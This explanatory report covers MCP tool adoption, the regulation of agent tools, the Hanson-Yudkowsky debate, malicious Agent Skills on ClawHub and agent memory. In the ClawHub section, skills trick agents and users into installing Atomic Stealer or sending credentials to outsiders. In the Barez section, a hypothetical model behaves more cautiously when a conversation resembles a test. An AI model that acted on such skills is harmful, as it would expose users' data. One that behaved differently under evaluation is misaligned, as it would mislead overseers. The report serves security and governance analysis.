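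The download counts leave out anyone who runs a server straight from its source code, reuses a stored copy or installs from a company's private mirror. They also leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors that users switch on inside products such as Claude's chat application. Four-fifths of the servers in the study have no matching download record. But a team that sets up a fresh virtual machine for every job may add to the total each time by reinstalling the same server, so 14 million monthly downloads could come from far fewer than 14 million users.

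Stein compared the downloads with usage records from Smithery. Software and IT tools made up about 90% of the downloads but 80% of the use, so the download data somewhat overrepresent programmers. The downloads are better evidence of a change in what people install than of how many people use MCP.

Downloads are also concentrated. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal, Stripe and Google account for under 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads that Stein recorded. A government that wanted to influence most current use could start with a fairly short list of companies. But users could switch to servers from thousands of independent developers, who would be much harder to influence.

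### From reading to acting

Stein used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sort the tools into three groups. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, for example by editing a file, sending an email or moving money. Human checkers agreed with the model's sorting 81% of the time.

Action tools rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The UK AI Security Institute's post gives the same end figure but a starting figure of 24%, and neither version explains the difference. The post probably uses an earlier run of the analysis, since several of its other figures also differ by a point or two. The rise is about 40 percentage points with either starting figure.

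A more serious problem is that the study counts each download of a server as a download of every tool on it, so a server with 20 action tools counts 20 times as much as an equally popular server with one. Some of the rise may therefore come from the way developers bundle their tools. If we count published tools without weighting them by downloads, only 36% can act, and about half just read.

People seem to have changed which servers they install. The increase came mainly from general-purpose servers that control a web browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's Playwright server. General-purpose tools of all kinds grew from 41% to 50% of downloads. This matters for regulation because the use and risk of a tool that only transfers cryptocurrency are obvious, but an inspector can't tell from a browser tool's name and description whether it will download a tax form or malware.

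### Where the tools go

About half of the downloads with a known location came from the United States and about a fifth from Western Europe. Stein gives the American share as 50% in one place and 57% in another, and the Chinese share as 5% in the text but 11% in a table. The regional figures cover only 528 servers with action tools on PyPI, up to October 2025, and PyPI's users are mostly in the West.

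Chinese sites, however, hold about 206,000 of the 369,000 valid MCP server listings that Tang and colleagues collected, or 56%. The listings came from 17 marketplaces, whose operators include companies in the United States, China, Canada, Sweden, Portugal and the Czech Republic. Six of the marketplaces are Chinese, including sites run by Baidu and Tencent.

These listings show that Chinese developers have local catalogues to choose from and don't have to rely on an American one. The American lead in downloads is therefore weak evidence of who could obtain a tool. The listings don't show that anybody in China uses the servers, and many are duplicates, since all 369,000 refer to only 124,267 separate projects.

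### A million tools and their substitutes

Tang and colleagues used those listings to build MCPacific, a map of MCP tools, in October 2026. They analysed the servers' source code rather than relying on developers' descriptions, and found 1,328,233 tools in seven programming languages.

This is about seven and a half times Stein's total, but the two counts, made eight months apart, used different methods, so the difference can't be read as growth. Stein included only projects with at least one star and only tools that their authors had listed clearly. Tang and colleagues drew on many more sites and could find tools that no introductory page mentions. The two studies also differ on what the tools are for. Stein puts 67% of them in software and IT, whereas the map puts 15% in software development, partly because it has separate categories for infrastructure, data, security and AI, much of which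 would count as IT in the earlier study.

The map is meant to show which tools can replace each other. The researchers used language models to build a tree of functions that branches into 58,915 specific capabilities and to assign 953,172 tools to them. Tools with the same capability should do the same job on the same kind of thing. For example, 18 tools from different servers send an email through Gmail. Their projects have 0 to 1,015 stars, and their developers had last updated them 15 to 480 days before the researchers collected the data.

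Of the tools on the map, 98.5% share their capability with at least one other tool, and 74.1% share it with at least 20 others. Of the 58,915 capabilities, 24.8%, or roughly 14,600, have only one tool each, but those tools make up only about 1.5% of the total.

Some apparent substitutes aren't real ones. In a sample of 200 tools, an AI model judged that 87% were classified correctly and that 85% of the pairs sharing a capability were comparable. The researchers' own answers on a subset agreed with the model's about 95% of the time. A few errors hardly matter for a tool with 20 apparent substitutes, but a tool with only one may have none.

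### Removing a capability by removing a tool

A regulator that wanted to stop agents from sending email through Gmail would have to deal with all 18 tools. A server on the map appears in about three listings on average, so the regulator could have to take down more than 50 entries across several countries. Copies that people had already installed would keep working, and a programmer could write another tool, probably with help from a coding agent. An agent with a browser tool could also open Gmail and click "Send" without a Gmail tool.

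But all 18 tools depend on Google. If Google refused their connections, they would stop working, however many copies existed. Companies that process payments, rent out computing power or sell goods can likewise refuse a request, whichever tool sends it. The number of substitutes for a tool can therefore be a poor measure of how hard it is to stop the activity.

This approach fails with tools that run entirely on the user's own machine. A program that guesses passwords for a stolen file needs no outside company's permission. Once the program is public and has several equivalents, removing any one of them from a registry does little more than inconvenience people. If the agent uses a hosted model, the model's provider may still be able to notice misuse and refuse to help, but with an open-weight model there may be no company that can intervene.

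Taking down the only tool for a capability may not remove the capability for long, although such capabilities look like better targets than those with many tools. Some, such as cryptographic proofs and managing pronunciation dictionaries, may have only one tool because few people want them, not because they are difficult to build. The projects behind these tools have a median of two stars, and they are somewhat more likely than others to have been active recently. If one of these tools suddenly became valuable, taking it down could give other developers a reason to write a replacement.

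Removing a tool still has some effect, because substitutes are rarely equally good. In 60% of the groups that Tang and colleagues compared, some projects were active and others weren't. Taking away the best-maintained tool would leave casual users with something less reliable, and some of them would give up.

The same redundancy helps when a particular tool is flawed. The researchers scanned 66,912 tools for security weaknesses, and 1.56% triggered at least one alert. They then looked closely at ten groups that together contained every type of alert, and each group also had tools with no alerts. The scan can raise false alerts and miss real flaws, but users can often drop a suspect tool without losing what it did for them. Removing tools is therefore a reasonable way to protect people from bad software, but a weak way to keep a capability from people who are looking for it.

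The map leaves out closed-source servers and those available only remotely. Their operators can shut them down, so MCP tools as a whole are probably somewhat easier to control than the public ones. Skills illustrate a separate problem, which is how well the operator of a public registry can police its contents.

### Hanson and Yudkowsky on shared parts

In a series of blog posts in late 2008, long before MCP, the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky debated whether improvements in AI would spread. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Yudkowsky thought a single AI could begin to improve itself and quickly leave everyone else behind. Hanson expected many projects to trade improvements and advance together.

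Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which would use its tools to build better tools, keep the results to itself and emerge when it could dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse, video conferencing and hypertext in 1968. Engelbart understood earlier than almost anyone how computers could help people build better computer tools, but his team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders and users. His next post listed conditions that keep competitors close together, including information leaks and shared standards, which make leaked information easier to use.

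On 3 December Yudkowsky replied that AI projects had too little in common for this to work. Someone writing a new AI program might obtain raw data from elsewhere, but could not buy what another system had learned and add it to the program. Even if two AIs ran the same code and saw the same apple, each would form its own concept of it, and their thoughts would be "effectively written in a different language". The problem would be worse if their designs differed. An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI with a different design. Its improvements would therefore remain within its own system, and each would help it make the next.

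Hanson answered three days later in "Shared AI Wins". He argued that new technologies usually start in many forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then converge. People learn what works, popular approaches become hard to displace, and anyone who sticks to an odd standard is marginalized. He said the researchers whose designs Yudkowsky had compared were visionaries with little reason to make their work compatible, whereas makers of commercial software try much harder to share. Hanson also thought that an AI would need a huge amount of content, meaning anything that helps it direct its attention well, and that a group with common standards could accumulate this faster than a loner starting from scratch.

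The spread of MCP supports Hanson's premise about standards. Companies that compete over models accept the same tools, and outside developers write thousands of them. Yudkowsky had said that improvements would stay within the projects that made them if projects remained as incompatible as they were in 2008. Projects' tools have since become more compatible, so a better browser server can help users of several rival companies' models in the same week.

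But a tool isn't learned content in Yudkowsky's sense. MCP carries descriptions, requests and results between a model and a program, and it doesn't transfer anything one model has learned into another's weights. Yudkowsky had already accepted that projects could share databases, and a search tool is closer to a shared database than to shared learned content. An adapter is the add-on that most resembles what he meant, but it generally works only with the model it was made for.

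People still disagree about how well this part of his argument has held up. In *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on foom*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant pointed out that developers routinely reuse what one network has learned in other applications. They can even combine two versions of an image generator by averaging their weights. Another participant was surprised to see this counted against Yudkowsky and thought that the averaging worked only for that kind of model.

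AIs can also get around the barrier by sharing knowledge in human language, a route that neither man said much about. Yudkowsky thought that AIs would need a special language to exchange what they knew, but today's models already share one because they learned from human writing. A model can read a tool description or a page of advice written for a different model, with no translation. This works for any knowledge that people or models can put into words, but not for abilities that exist only as patterns in the weights, which may be most of what makes one model better than another.

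A shared standard also doesn't prevent one project from pulling ahead. A laboratory can use every public tool and publish none of its own. It would be better placed than UberTool, which had to develop everything itself, because outsiders would give it free improvements. Stein's figures cover only public tools, so they can't show how common this is. And if the leader's advantage lies in its base model, tools that help everyone equally will leave its lead unchanged.

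MCP also doesn't settle the debate's central question of how fast an AI could improve if it worked on its own design. The servers that developers build with AI assistance are a modest example of tools helping to make tools. Thousands of people build them separately, much as Hanson would have expected. But Claude Code accounts for 69% of the servers with detected AI assistance, so a large part of this community depends on one company's product.

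## Agent Skills, OpenClaw and the policing of a public registry

An MCP server gives a model tools to call, while a skill gives it instructions for doing a job. Writing a skill takes no programming, and in February 2026 people were adding hundreds a day to ClawHub, the registry for a free AI agent called OpenClaw. Some of those people were criminals, and ClawHub's attempts to keep them out show what the operator of a public registry can and can't control.

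### How an agent reads a skill

The Agent Skills format, which Anthropic designed, requires only one file, `SKILL.md`. The file starts with a name of up to 64 characters and a description of up to 1,024. The rest is instructions, which the author can write in any way that helps. The same folder may also hold scripts, reference documents and templates.

Everything in a model's context takes up limited space and costs money, so agents load skills in stages. Agent Skills' *Specification* describes three:

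1. When the agent starts, the harness gives the model the name and description of every installed skill, at about 100 tokens each.
2. When a task matches a description, the model reads the full `SKILL.md`, which should be under 5,000 tokens.
3. The model opens the other files, or runs the scripts, only if it needs them.

An agent with 50 skills therefore starts with about 5,000 tokens of descriptions, even if the full instructions would come to 250,000.

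Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives the example of a skill for PDF files. Claude already understood PDFs well but had trouble editing them, for instance to fill in a form. The skill's main file points to a second file about forms, which Claude reads only when there is a form to fill in. The skill also includes a Python script that lists the form's fields. Claude can run it without reading either the script or the PDF.

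This saves tokens, but an agent may run code that neither the model nor the user has looked at. Anthropic warned that a malicious skill could make Claude send private data to an outsider, and advised users to install skills only from sources they trust and to audit the rest.

### Rivals adopt the format

Anthropic introduced skills on 16 October 2025 and published the format as an open standard on 18 December. By then OpenAI had already put experimental support for skills in the code of Codex, where Willison found it. He had Claude Opus 4.5 write a skill for making plug-ins for Datasette, his data-publishing software, and installed it in Codex. Willison noted that OpenAI had added skills to Codex's documentation by 20 December. The current version of that documentation, *Agent Skills*, says that skills build on the open standard.

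By June 2026 the Agent Skills website listed 37 products that read the format, including Google's Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Mistral's Vibe and ByteDance's TRAE. The list also included Google's AI Edge Gallery, which runs open models on a phone, so no provider can refuse to help with a harmful skill.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw is a harness that people run on their own computers and instruct through messaging apps such as Telegram and Signal. It can use Claude, OpenAI's GPT models or DeepSeek's models, and many users connect it to their email, calendars and files. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian programmer, released the first version in November 2025 under a different name. By January it was called Clawdbot, and Anthropic complained that this infringed its trademark. In response, Steinberger renamed it Moltbot on 27 January and then OpenClaw three days later, but the complaint did not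 slow the software's spread.

On 2 March 2026 OpenClaw had 247,000 stars on GitHub and 47,700 forks, which are copies of the project under other people's accounts. Neither figure shows how many people used it, since people star projects they never install and rarely change their forks. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, could find 55,561 running copies. This count leaves out copies that outsiders can't reach, so the true number was probably higher.

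Chinese developers adapted OpenClaw to DeepSeek's models and domestic messaging apps, and the technology companies Tencent and Z.ai announced services based on it. In March the Chinese government restricted its use in state agencies, state-owned enterprises and banks, citing risks such as leaks and unauthorised deletion of data, while local governments in several technology and manufacturing centres announced measures to build an industry around it. The restrictions covered workplaces where the state can decide what staff install, but they could not withdraw the program from circulation because its licence lets anyone copy it.

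### Malware on ClawHub

At first, ClawHub's only requirement for uploading a skill was a GitHub account at least one week old, according to The Hacker News (2026), a security news site. This would stop someone acting on impulse, but an attacker could open several accounts and wait a week.

In early February the security company Koi audited all 2,857 skills on the registry. Koi (2026) reports that 341 of them, or 12%, were malicious, and that 335 of those apparently belonged to one campaign. The report is written in the voice of Alex, an OpenClaw bot that helped with the audit, but a human researcher, Oren Yomtov, checked every finding.

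The 335 skills looked like useful products, such as cryptocurrency wallets, YouTube summarisers and programs for keeping software up to date. Each had a professional-looking page with a "prerequisites" section. Windows users had to download a program from GitHub, in a password-protected archive that antivirus software couldn't scan. Mac users had to copy a command from a website and run it. The command installed Atomic Stealer, a program that collects passwords, browser data and the contents of cryptocurrency wallets. Criminals can rent it for $500 to $1,000 a month.

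The harmful program was on another site, so a scanner that looked only at the skill's folder would have found little more than instructions and a link. The other six malicious skills used different methods. Two did search Polymarket, a betting site, but one line among hundreds gave an attacker control of the computer whenever the user ran a search. Another posed as a weather tool and sent the agent's stored credentials to an outside address.

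There is little doubt that the attacks Koi reported were real. Koi sells software for this kind of problem and so has a reason to emphasise it, but it published the names of all 341 skills, and other companies found similar attacks. The Hacker News reports that OpenSourceMalware identified the same campaign and the server behind it. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, reports that Trend Micro confirmed the Atomic Stealer skills and that Bitdefender found malicious code in about 17% of the OpenClaw skills it analysed. Koi doesn't say how many people the skills harmed, though, and a malicious skill can only do harm if someone installs it.

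### ClawHub's response

Steinberger soon let any signed-in user report skills, with up to 20 active reports at a time, and ClawHub would automatically hide a skill that more than three people had reported. This relies on users noticing a problem, and Atomic Stealer may have taken their passwords by then. It also lets anyone who controls four accounts hide a legitimate skill.

Reporting skills one at a time is a slow way to deal with an attacker who uploads in bulk. Koi's list includes more than two dozen YouTube summarisers whose names differ only in their last five characters. If users get one hidden, the others stay up until enough people report each of them.

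Koi gave ClawHub the full list for removal and kept scanning. By 16 February the registry had grown to over 10,700 skills, and Koi's count of malicious ones had more than doubled to 824, though their share of the registry had fallen from 12% to less than 8%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners, so even a user looking for protection could install malware.

ClawHub had also begun to scan skills automatically. By March it was showing results from VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and from its own scanner, which used a language model. Holzbauer and colleagues found that ClawHub's scanner had flagged 5,973 of the 14,244 skills for which it had results. The flagged skills were still on the site, with the scanner's verdict attached. Users who see warnings on two in five skills will probably learn to ignore them, unless most of the warnings are right.

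### How far to trust the alarms

In an earlier study, *Agent Skills in the Wild*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) show why scanners can raise so many alarms. They collected skills from two other registries in December 2025, only two months after Anthropic introduced Agent Skills. After removing duplicates, very short skills and skills not in English, they had 31,132. Their software searched each skill for risky patterns, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then judged whether the matches were real problems. They concluded that 26.1% of the skills had at least one vulnerability.

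They use "vulnerability" to cover deliberate theft, careless programming and anything else that could do harm, because their software couldn't reliably tell these apart. A skill counts as vulnerable if it steals passwords, but also if it merely relies on other software without specifying which version. That is poor practice, since someone could later tamper with the other software.

Liu and colleagues also report that 5.2% of the skills had patterns that strongly suggest malicious intent. They chose these patterns in advance and did not investigate the motives of each skill's author. One of the patterns is downloading a script and running it, which many legitimate installers also do.

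The scanner applied the definition fairly well. Two security researchers labelled 200 skills by hand. Their labels confirmed 86.7% of the scanner's alarms, and the scanner found 82.5% of the skills they considered vulnerable. After allowing for errors, Liu and colleagues put the true share of vulnerable skills between 23% and 30%. They may have missed some of the worst skills, because they had to leave out 7,353 whose repositories no longer existed. Some of those may have disappeared because someone discovered they were harmful.

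Holzbauer and colleagues asked whether different scanners agree. They collected 238,180 distinct skills from GitHub and three registries: ClawHub, skills.sh and SkillsDirectory. They compared the registries' own scanners with a free scanner from Cisco and one they built using GPT-5.3.

| Scanner | Share of ClawHub skills flagged | Share of skills.sh skills flagged |
|---|---|---|
| ClawHub's own scanner | 41.9% | not used |
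| VirusTotal | 36.2% | not used |
| Agent Trust Hub | not used | 13.8% |
| Snyk | not used | 7.7% |
| Socket | not used | 3.8% |
| The researchers' GPT-5.3 scanner | 38.8% | 27.3% |
| Cisco's scanner | 16.7% | 14.0% |

All five scanners used on skills.sh had checked the same 27,111 skills. Of these, 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, but 72% of those by only one, and just 33 by all five.

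The GPT-5.3 scanner flagged 33% of the skills that Cisco's scanner had flagged. It flagged about 27% of all skills on skills.sh, so roughly 27% of Cisco's flagged skills would be expected to overlap by chance. The two scanners may be designed to detect different problems, but a flag from one hardly confirms a flag from the other.

### Checking a skill against its project

A skill that reads the passwords for a company's servers looks alarming by itself, but it makes sense in a project for managing those servers. Holzbauer and colleagues therefore looked at the GitHub projects around skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own had rated as high risks. They randomly sampled 3,000 of the 8,153 such cases and could examine 2,887 of them. They used a language model to assess, from part of each project's introduction and up to three of its files, whether the skill fitted the project and whether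 the project itself looked malicious.

Only 15 cases, or 0.52%, still looked suspicious. The check cost about one cent per skill, so a registry could afford to run it regularly.

The 0.52% is a share of skills that two scanners had already flagged, so it isn't an estimate for skills in general. It also leaves out ClawHub, because ClawHub stores skills itself and there was no GitHub project to compare them with. The study therefore doesn't contradict Koi's finding of 341 malicious skills on ClawHub.

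An attacker who knows about the check can also write a convincing project around a malicious skill. To test the method, two researchers manually reviewed 20 of the flagged projects. They judged 18 to be harmless, and the other two were no longer available. But if one in ten flagged projects were malicious, a sample of 18 would still contain none about 15% of the time.

The study is still good evidence that most scanner alarms outside ClawHub are false. Automatic scanning could help a registry decide which skills to examine first, but deleting everything a scanner flagged would mostly remove legitimate skills.

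### Skills that change hands

A scan also can't show what a skill will contain next month. The registry skills.sh sends users to GitHub for the skills it lists instead of storing them itself. If an author changes her GitHub user name, the old name may become available. Somebody else can then register it, create a repository with the same title as the original and fill it with malware. Anyone who installs the skill through the registry will get the malware.

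Holzbauer and colleagues found 121 skills on skills.sh and SkillsDirectory that an attacker could have taken over like this, all of them dependent on seven abandoned repositories. Most had few users, with a median of 25 downloads among those on skills.sh, but one had 2,032. The researchers registered the old user names themselves to keep attackers out, and advised the two registries to store their own copies.

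ClawHub already stores its own copies of skills, which protects it from such takeovers and gives it more control. When it deletes a skill, it deletes the copy that users would have installed. If skills.sh removes a listing, the skill's folder remains on GitHub, and anyone with the address can still install it.

### Skills that do what they promise

Scanning mainly protects users from skills that harm the person who installs them, such as a fake wallet tracker, because scanners check for things that users wouldn't want on their own computers. It is less useful against a skill for breaking into company networks, which may work exactly as described and harms someone other than the installer.

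They do flag some skills that could help an attacker. Liu and colleagues' software flagged 67.4% of the skills for security testing, the highest share of any category. Many of these are legitimate tools for professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission, using the same techniques as criminals. Liu and colleagues recommend that a person review such skills, because the software can't determine what the author or user intends.

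Checking a skill against its project can make this problem worse. Holzbauer and colleagues did not count a flagged skill as suspicious if it belonged to a project for security tools. That is reasonable when the aim is to protect the person installing the skill, because a project that openly offers hacking tools isn't deceiving its users. But an effective hacking skill then passes the check because its description is honest.

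A dangerous skill may also contain no code for a scanner to find. It could be a few pages of advice that help a model plan an attack. To judge it, a registry would have to test how much better a model does with the skill than without it, and repeat the test whenever a much better model came out. Neither Koi nor the two academic teams ran such tests, so their results don't show how many public skills give people a dangerous ability, or whether any add much to what a good model can already do.

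### Taking a skill back

A registry can't remove a skill that people have already installed. OpenAI says, for example, that Codex users disable a skill in their own settings file.

Copies also remain on other sites. Holzbauer and colleagues downloaded about 296,000 skills, of which 238,180 were distinct, so roughly a fifth were exact duplicates. They would have counted a copy with one altered word as a new skill, so there were probably many near-duplicates as well.

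The closest thing to a recall is Clawdex, a skill that Koi released along with its audit. It checks the skills on a user's computer against Koi's list of malicious ones, including any the user installed before Koi identified them as malicious. This could work well against Atomic Stealer, because people whose passwords are at risk want to get rid of the skill responsible, but it would do nothing about a hacking skill that the user installed deliberately and wants to keep.

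Harness makers could go further and block known skills automatically. Users of a commercial product might have to accept this, but OpenClaw's users could remove the block, since its licence lets them change the code, or run one of the 47,700 forks.

Rewriting makes a skill even harder to recall. The developer who says he rebuilt Claude Code's main features overnight was working from a large program, but a skill's main file should be under 500 lines, according to the format's guidelines. Someone who has read it could write a new version from memory or ask a model to do it, and a search for copies of the original text would not find the rewrite.

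A registry therefore has its best chance to stop a dangerous skill before publishing it. But ClawHub gained about 7,800 skills in roughly two weeks, or more than 500 a day. Liu and colleagues' experts took 15 to 30 minutes to examine each skill. At that speed, checking every new upload would have taken at least 16 full-time reviewers, which a large company could afford but a free project only a few months old probably couldn't.

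ClawHub could have used automatic checks to pick out the skills that looked most dangerous and had people review only those. The reviewers could also have asked whether a skill that worked as promised would help someone do serious harm. A rejected author could still put the skill on GitHub, but fewer people would find it there.

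## Memory modules and skills that agents write for themselves

ClawHub can check a skill when somebody uploads it, but no registry checks the notes and skills that an agent writes for itself and keeps on its user's computer. Such notes can improve an agent's performance a lot. In the experiment where GPT-5.4 improved its own harness, twelve stored lessons raised the score more than any other component did.

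### How a memory module works

A model's context is limited, so during a long job the harness has to shorten or drop older text. MemGPT, a research system from 2023, uses a solution from operating systems. When a computer runs short of working memory, it moves some data to its disk and fetches it when a program needs it. According to *MUSE-Autoskill* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2026), MemGPT does the same with text, moving it between the context and an outside store.

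Helwig (2026), in *Memory as Infrastructure*, describes a plainer design. His free memory system for Claude Code, SIx Harness, grew out of eight months' work on a single program of 633,000 lines. It works roughly like this:

1. The software collects project documents, transcripts of past sessions and the history of changes to the code. At the end of each session it also proposes a list of decisions and failed approaches to remember.
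2. The agent usually sorts these proposals, and Helwig reviews its choices in batches. Together they kept 59 of 154 decisions and 47 of 186 dead ends.
3. A database file on the user's computer stores the collected text as 19,065 short passages, with two indexes. One finds passages that share words with a search. The other compares lists of numbers that represent meaning, so a search for "kettle" might find a passage about boiling water.
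4. When the user types a request, fixed rules check whether it involves building, investigating or deciding something. If it does, they look for stored items that share enough rare words with it.
5. The harness puts any match into the model's context, for example as a warning that a component already exists.
6. The software regularly takes in new material, and it warns the agent about old claims that may no longer be true.

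Helwig made the rules in step 4 strict because irrelevant reminders do harm. An earlier version showed warnings about old claims on roughly four in five relevant requests, and people learn to skip a warning that appears so often. Having the right text in the context isn't always enough either. Early in the project, the agent proposed building a component that already existed in three sessions in a row, although the component's design documents were in the context each time.

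Helwig's record is good evidence of how such a module runs, but not of how much it helps. The record covers one project, which he did not compare with the same work done without the memory.

### One method over three sessions

*A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah et al., 2026) distinguishes records of facts and events from knowledge of procedures. A supplier's address is a fact, and "the supplier rejected Tuesday's order" records an event. A way of preparing orders that suppliers will accept is a procedure, the kind of knowledge a skill holds.

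Suppose the kitchenware shop's agent has to send a supplier an order as a spreadsheet.

1. In the first session, the agent enters formulas for the totals. The supplier's website doesn't calculate formulas, so it treats the totals as empty and rejects the order. The agent writes a note saying why.
2. In the second session, the memory module finds the note and the harness adds it to the context. The agent works out the totals itself, enters them as plain numbers, and the website accepts the order. The agent then saves the method as a skill, leaving out the supplier's name and prices: if the receiving program doesn't calculate formulas, replace them with their values and check that no total is empty. The owner of the shop publishes the folder.
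3. In the third session, a developer at a bicycle company installs the skill. Her agent, which runs on a different company's model, prepares its first order correctly.

The note in the first session was useful only to the shop, but the skill could help anyone who sends spreadsheets to a program that doesn't calculate formulas.

### Self-written skills on new tasks

The remedy in this example comes from a skill that a model wrote during an experiment. Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Raw Experience to Skill Consumption*, had six models attempt half of the tasks in each of five fields: household chores in a simulated home, spreadsheets, software repairs, web search and tool calls. A model then read the records and condensed them into one skill. The model that had made the attempts, with its weights unchanged, then attempted the other half of the tasks with and without the skill.

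Five of the six models wrote skills, for themselves and for each other, which makes 150 combinations of writer, user and field. The skill raised the score in 75% of them and lowered it in 25%, and the average gain was about 2.3 points. In the 25 cases where a model used a skill it had written itself, the average gain was about 2.4 points, with 19 improvements and 5 declines. Some of these changes are small enough to be due to chance.

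A few gains were much larger. GPT-5.4 scored 37.2% on spreadsheets without a skill and 41.5% with one it had written. It scored 51.8% with a skill that Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a weaker model, had written from the same records. Doing a task well and writing good instructions for it seem to be different abilities.

It is also hard to tell whether a skill is useful by reading it. Huang and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 pairs of skills and asked which would help more. It chose correctly 46.4% of the time, no better than chance. When the true difference was at least 5 points, it was right only 15.8% of the time, because the skill that read better was often the worse one. The useful skills named specific failures and what to do about them, while the others gave general advice. When the researchers told GPT-5.4 to look for such features, its accuracy rose to 73.8%, though they had identified the features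 from comparisons in the same experiment. A registry's reviewers could easily misjudge a skill if they only read it.

### The same skills in another agent

Lin, Li and colleagues at ByteDance tested whether one agent's skills would help another. Their own agent, MUSE, attempted 75 practical tasks, such as analysing data and processing documents, and wrote skills from its usable attempts. Codex and Claude Code did the same. The researchers then loaded each set of skills, unchanged, into a fourth agent, Hermes. All four agents used GPT-5.5, so any differences in the results didn't come from the base model.

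| Skills given to Hermes | Average score on 75 tasks |
|---|---|
| None | 37.2% |
| Written by Codex | 37.0% |
| Written by Claude Code | 46.0% |
| Written by people | 48.0% |
| Written by MUSE | 51.9% |

MUSE's skills were tested on the same tasks they came from, unlike those in Huang and colleagues' study, so a skill could contain much of the answer. One task was to write a controller for a car's cruise control. MUSE succeeded in two of five runs, then saved a skill containing the equation, advice on tuning it and the file format that the automatic grader required. With that skill, Hermes's success rate rose from 20% to 60%.

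MUSE produced usable skills for only 47 of the tasks. On those tasks, Hermes scored 59.0% without skills and 82.8% with MUSE's skills. On the other 28, the published averages imply that Hermes scored under 1% without skills and about 21% with human-written ones. MUSE's skills thus made Hermes more reliable at tasks MUSE could already do at least occasionally, while people could supply methods that the agents hadn't found.

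MUSE used about 364,000 tokens to write a skill, and a typical later run used 80,000 fewer tokens than before, so after about five runs a skill had saved as many tokens as it took to write.

### When the reader is a different model

In a separate test, Huang and colleagues gave all six models the same two spreadsheet skills. The skill based on GPT-5.4's attempts raised every model's score, by 1.8 to 9.5 points. The skill based on attempts by Qwen 3.5 9B, initially the weakest model, lowered GPT-5.4's score by 2 points. *SkillGen* (2026) likewise reports that, of 120 transfers between models, 42% raised the score by more than 5 points but 30% lowered it.

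Skills may work better when they draw on the experience of several models rather than one. *Managing Procedural Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) reports a test on workplace tasks in which skills drawn from several models' records reached 73.1% accuracy, 13.7 points above the best skills drawn from a single model's records.

The most striking case is robotics. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve* (2026), skills from GPT-6 Astra raised GPT-5.6 Sol's result on easy real-world tasks from 13.3% to 70.0%. *Review the Episodes, Refine the Lessons* (2026) reports that notes written by Astra more than doubled the success rate of Gemini 3.8 Flash. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash also improved, but it made one mistake equally often with and without the notes. In 19% of its lifting moves, it set the gripper to about the width of the object, so it never squeezed. Astra's notes had left out this kind of detail, so the model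 couldn't learn it from them.

### Barez on systems that keep learning

In the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026), Oxford researcher Fazl Barez argues that learning after release would undermine the tests that companies and governments carry out before it. Developers currently train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate it and then release it. The evaluation stays valid because users receive the model that the evaluators tested. If the weights kept changing in response to users, the evaluation would describe a model that no longer existed.

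Barez imagines a programming assistant called CodeBot that passes its tests, then learns from its users for six months and changes in ways nobody has to intend. Some users are security researchers, so it gets better at attacking software. Users who object to a refusal often turn out to have a legitimate reason, so CodeBot gradually refuses less. It may also start to behave more cautiously whenever a conversation resembles a test.

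Barez thinks this kind of learning is still fairly far off for the leading models. Learning new tasks tends to damage a model's performance on old ones, an obstacle that *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) also mentions. Barez explicitly leaves memory out of his argument. If a memory module retrieves harmful text, someone can delete the text, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from a model's weights.

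Barez has since helped to extend the argument as a co-author of *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues. The paper counts stored memories and skills as a form of continual learning, because they change how a system behaves from one session to the next. Each user's version changes differently, so evaluators can't test every version after every change. The paper proposes that evaluators let a system build up experience in a simulated setting, pausing its learning at intervals to test it. They could also use the results to train a monitor that forecasts how a particular user's system will develop.

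Pacchiardi and colleagues see two ways this could fail. Small differences in experience might grow into large differences in behaviour, as small errors do in weather forecasts. Some behaviour might also appear only after a series of experiences that the evaluators never tested.

Their examples of safety getting worse come from long conversations and from retraining, and they call the same problem in memory stores "plausible". The evidence that abilities change is stronger. In *Space-X* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), an agent repeatedly revised its own tools, skills and memory while the base model, GPT-6-sol, stayed fixed. Its score on ViewSpatial, a test of reasoning about positions and viewpoints, rose from 53.2% to 80.0%. The study doesn't isolate memory's contribution, but an evaluator who had tested only the original system would have badly underestimated the later one.

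### What a repeated evaluation would miss

Evaluators could catch some of these changes by installing the most popular public skills and rerunning their tests. A company that offers memory as part of its own product could test it with realistic histories. Evaluators could also follow Huang and colleagues by letting an agent practise on half of the dangerous tasks and write skills from the experience, then testing it on the other half. At a few hundred thousand tokens per skill, this would add little to the cost of a serious evaluation.

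Private stores are much harder to cover. SIx Harness keeps its memory on the user's machine and sends none of it to a cloud service for indexing. Claude is a hosted model, so Anthropic receives the passages that the harness adds to the context, but not the thousands left in the database. If the user ran an open-weight model on the same machine, no outside company would receive any of the passages.

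When a provider releases a new model version, users can also attach the memory store they built with the old one, and testing the new version with an empty memory does not cover that combination. Outsiders may not know which version they are using. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served* reviewed the public documentation of 13 providers and found none that let a reader fully trace a published safety evaluation to the system that users receive.

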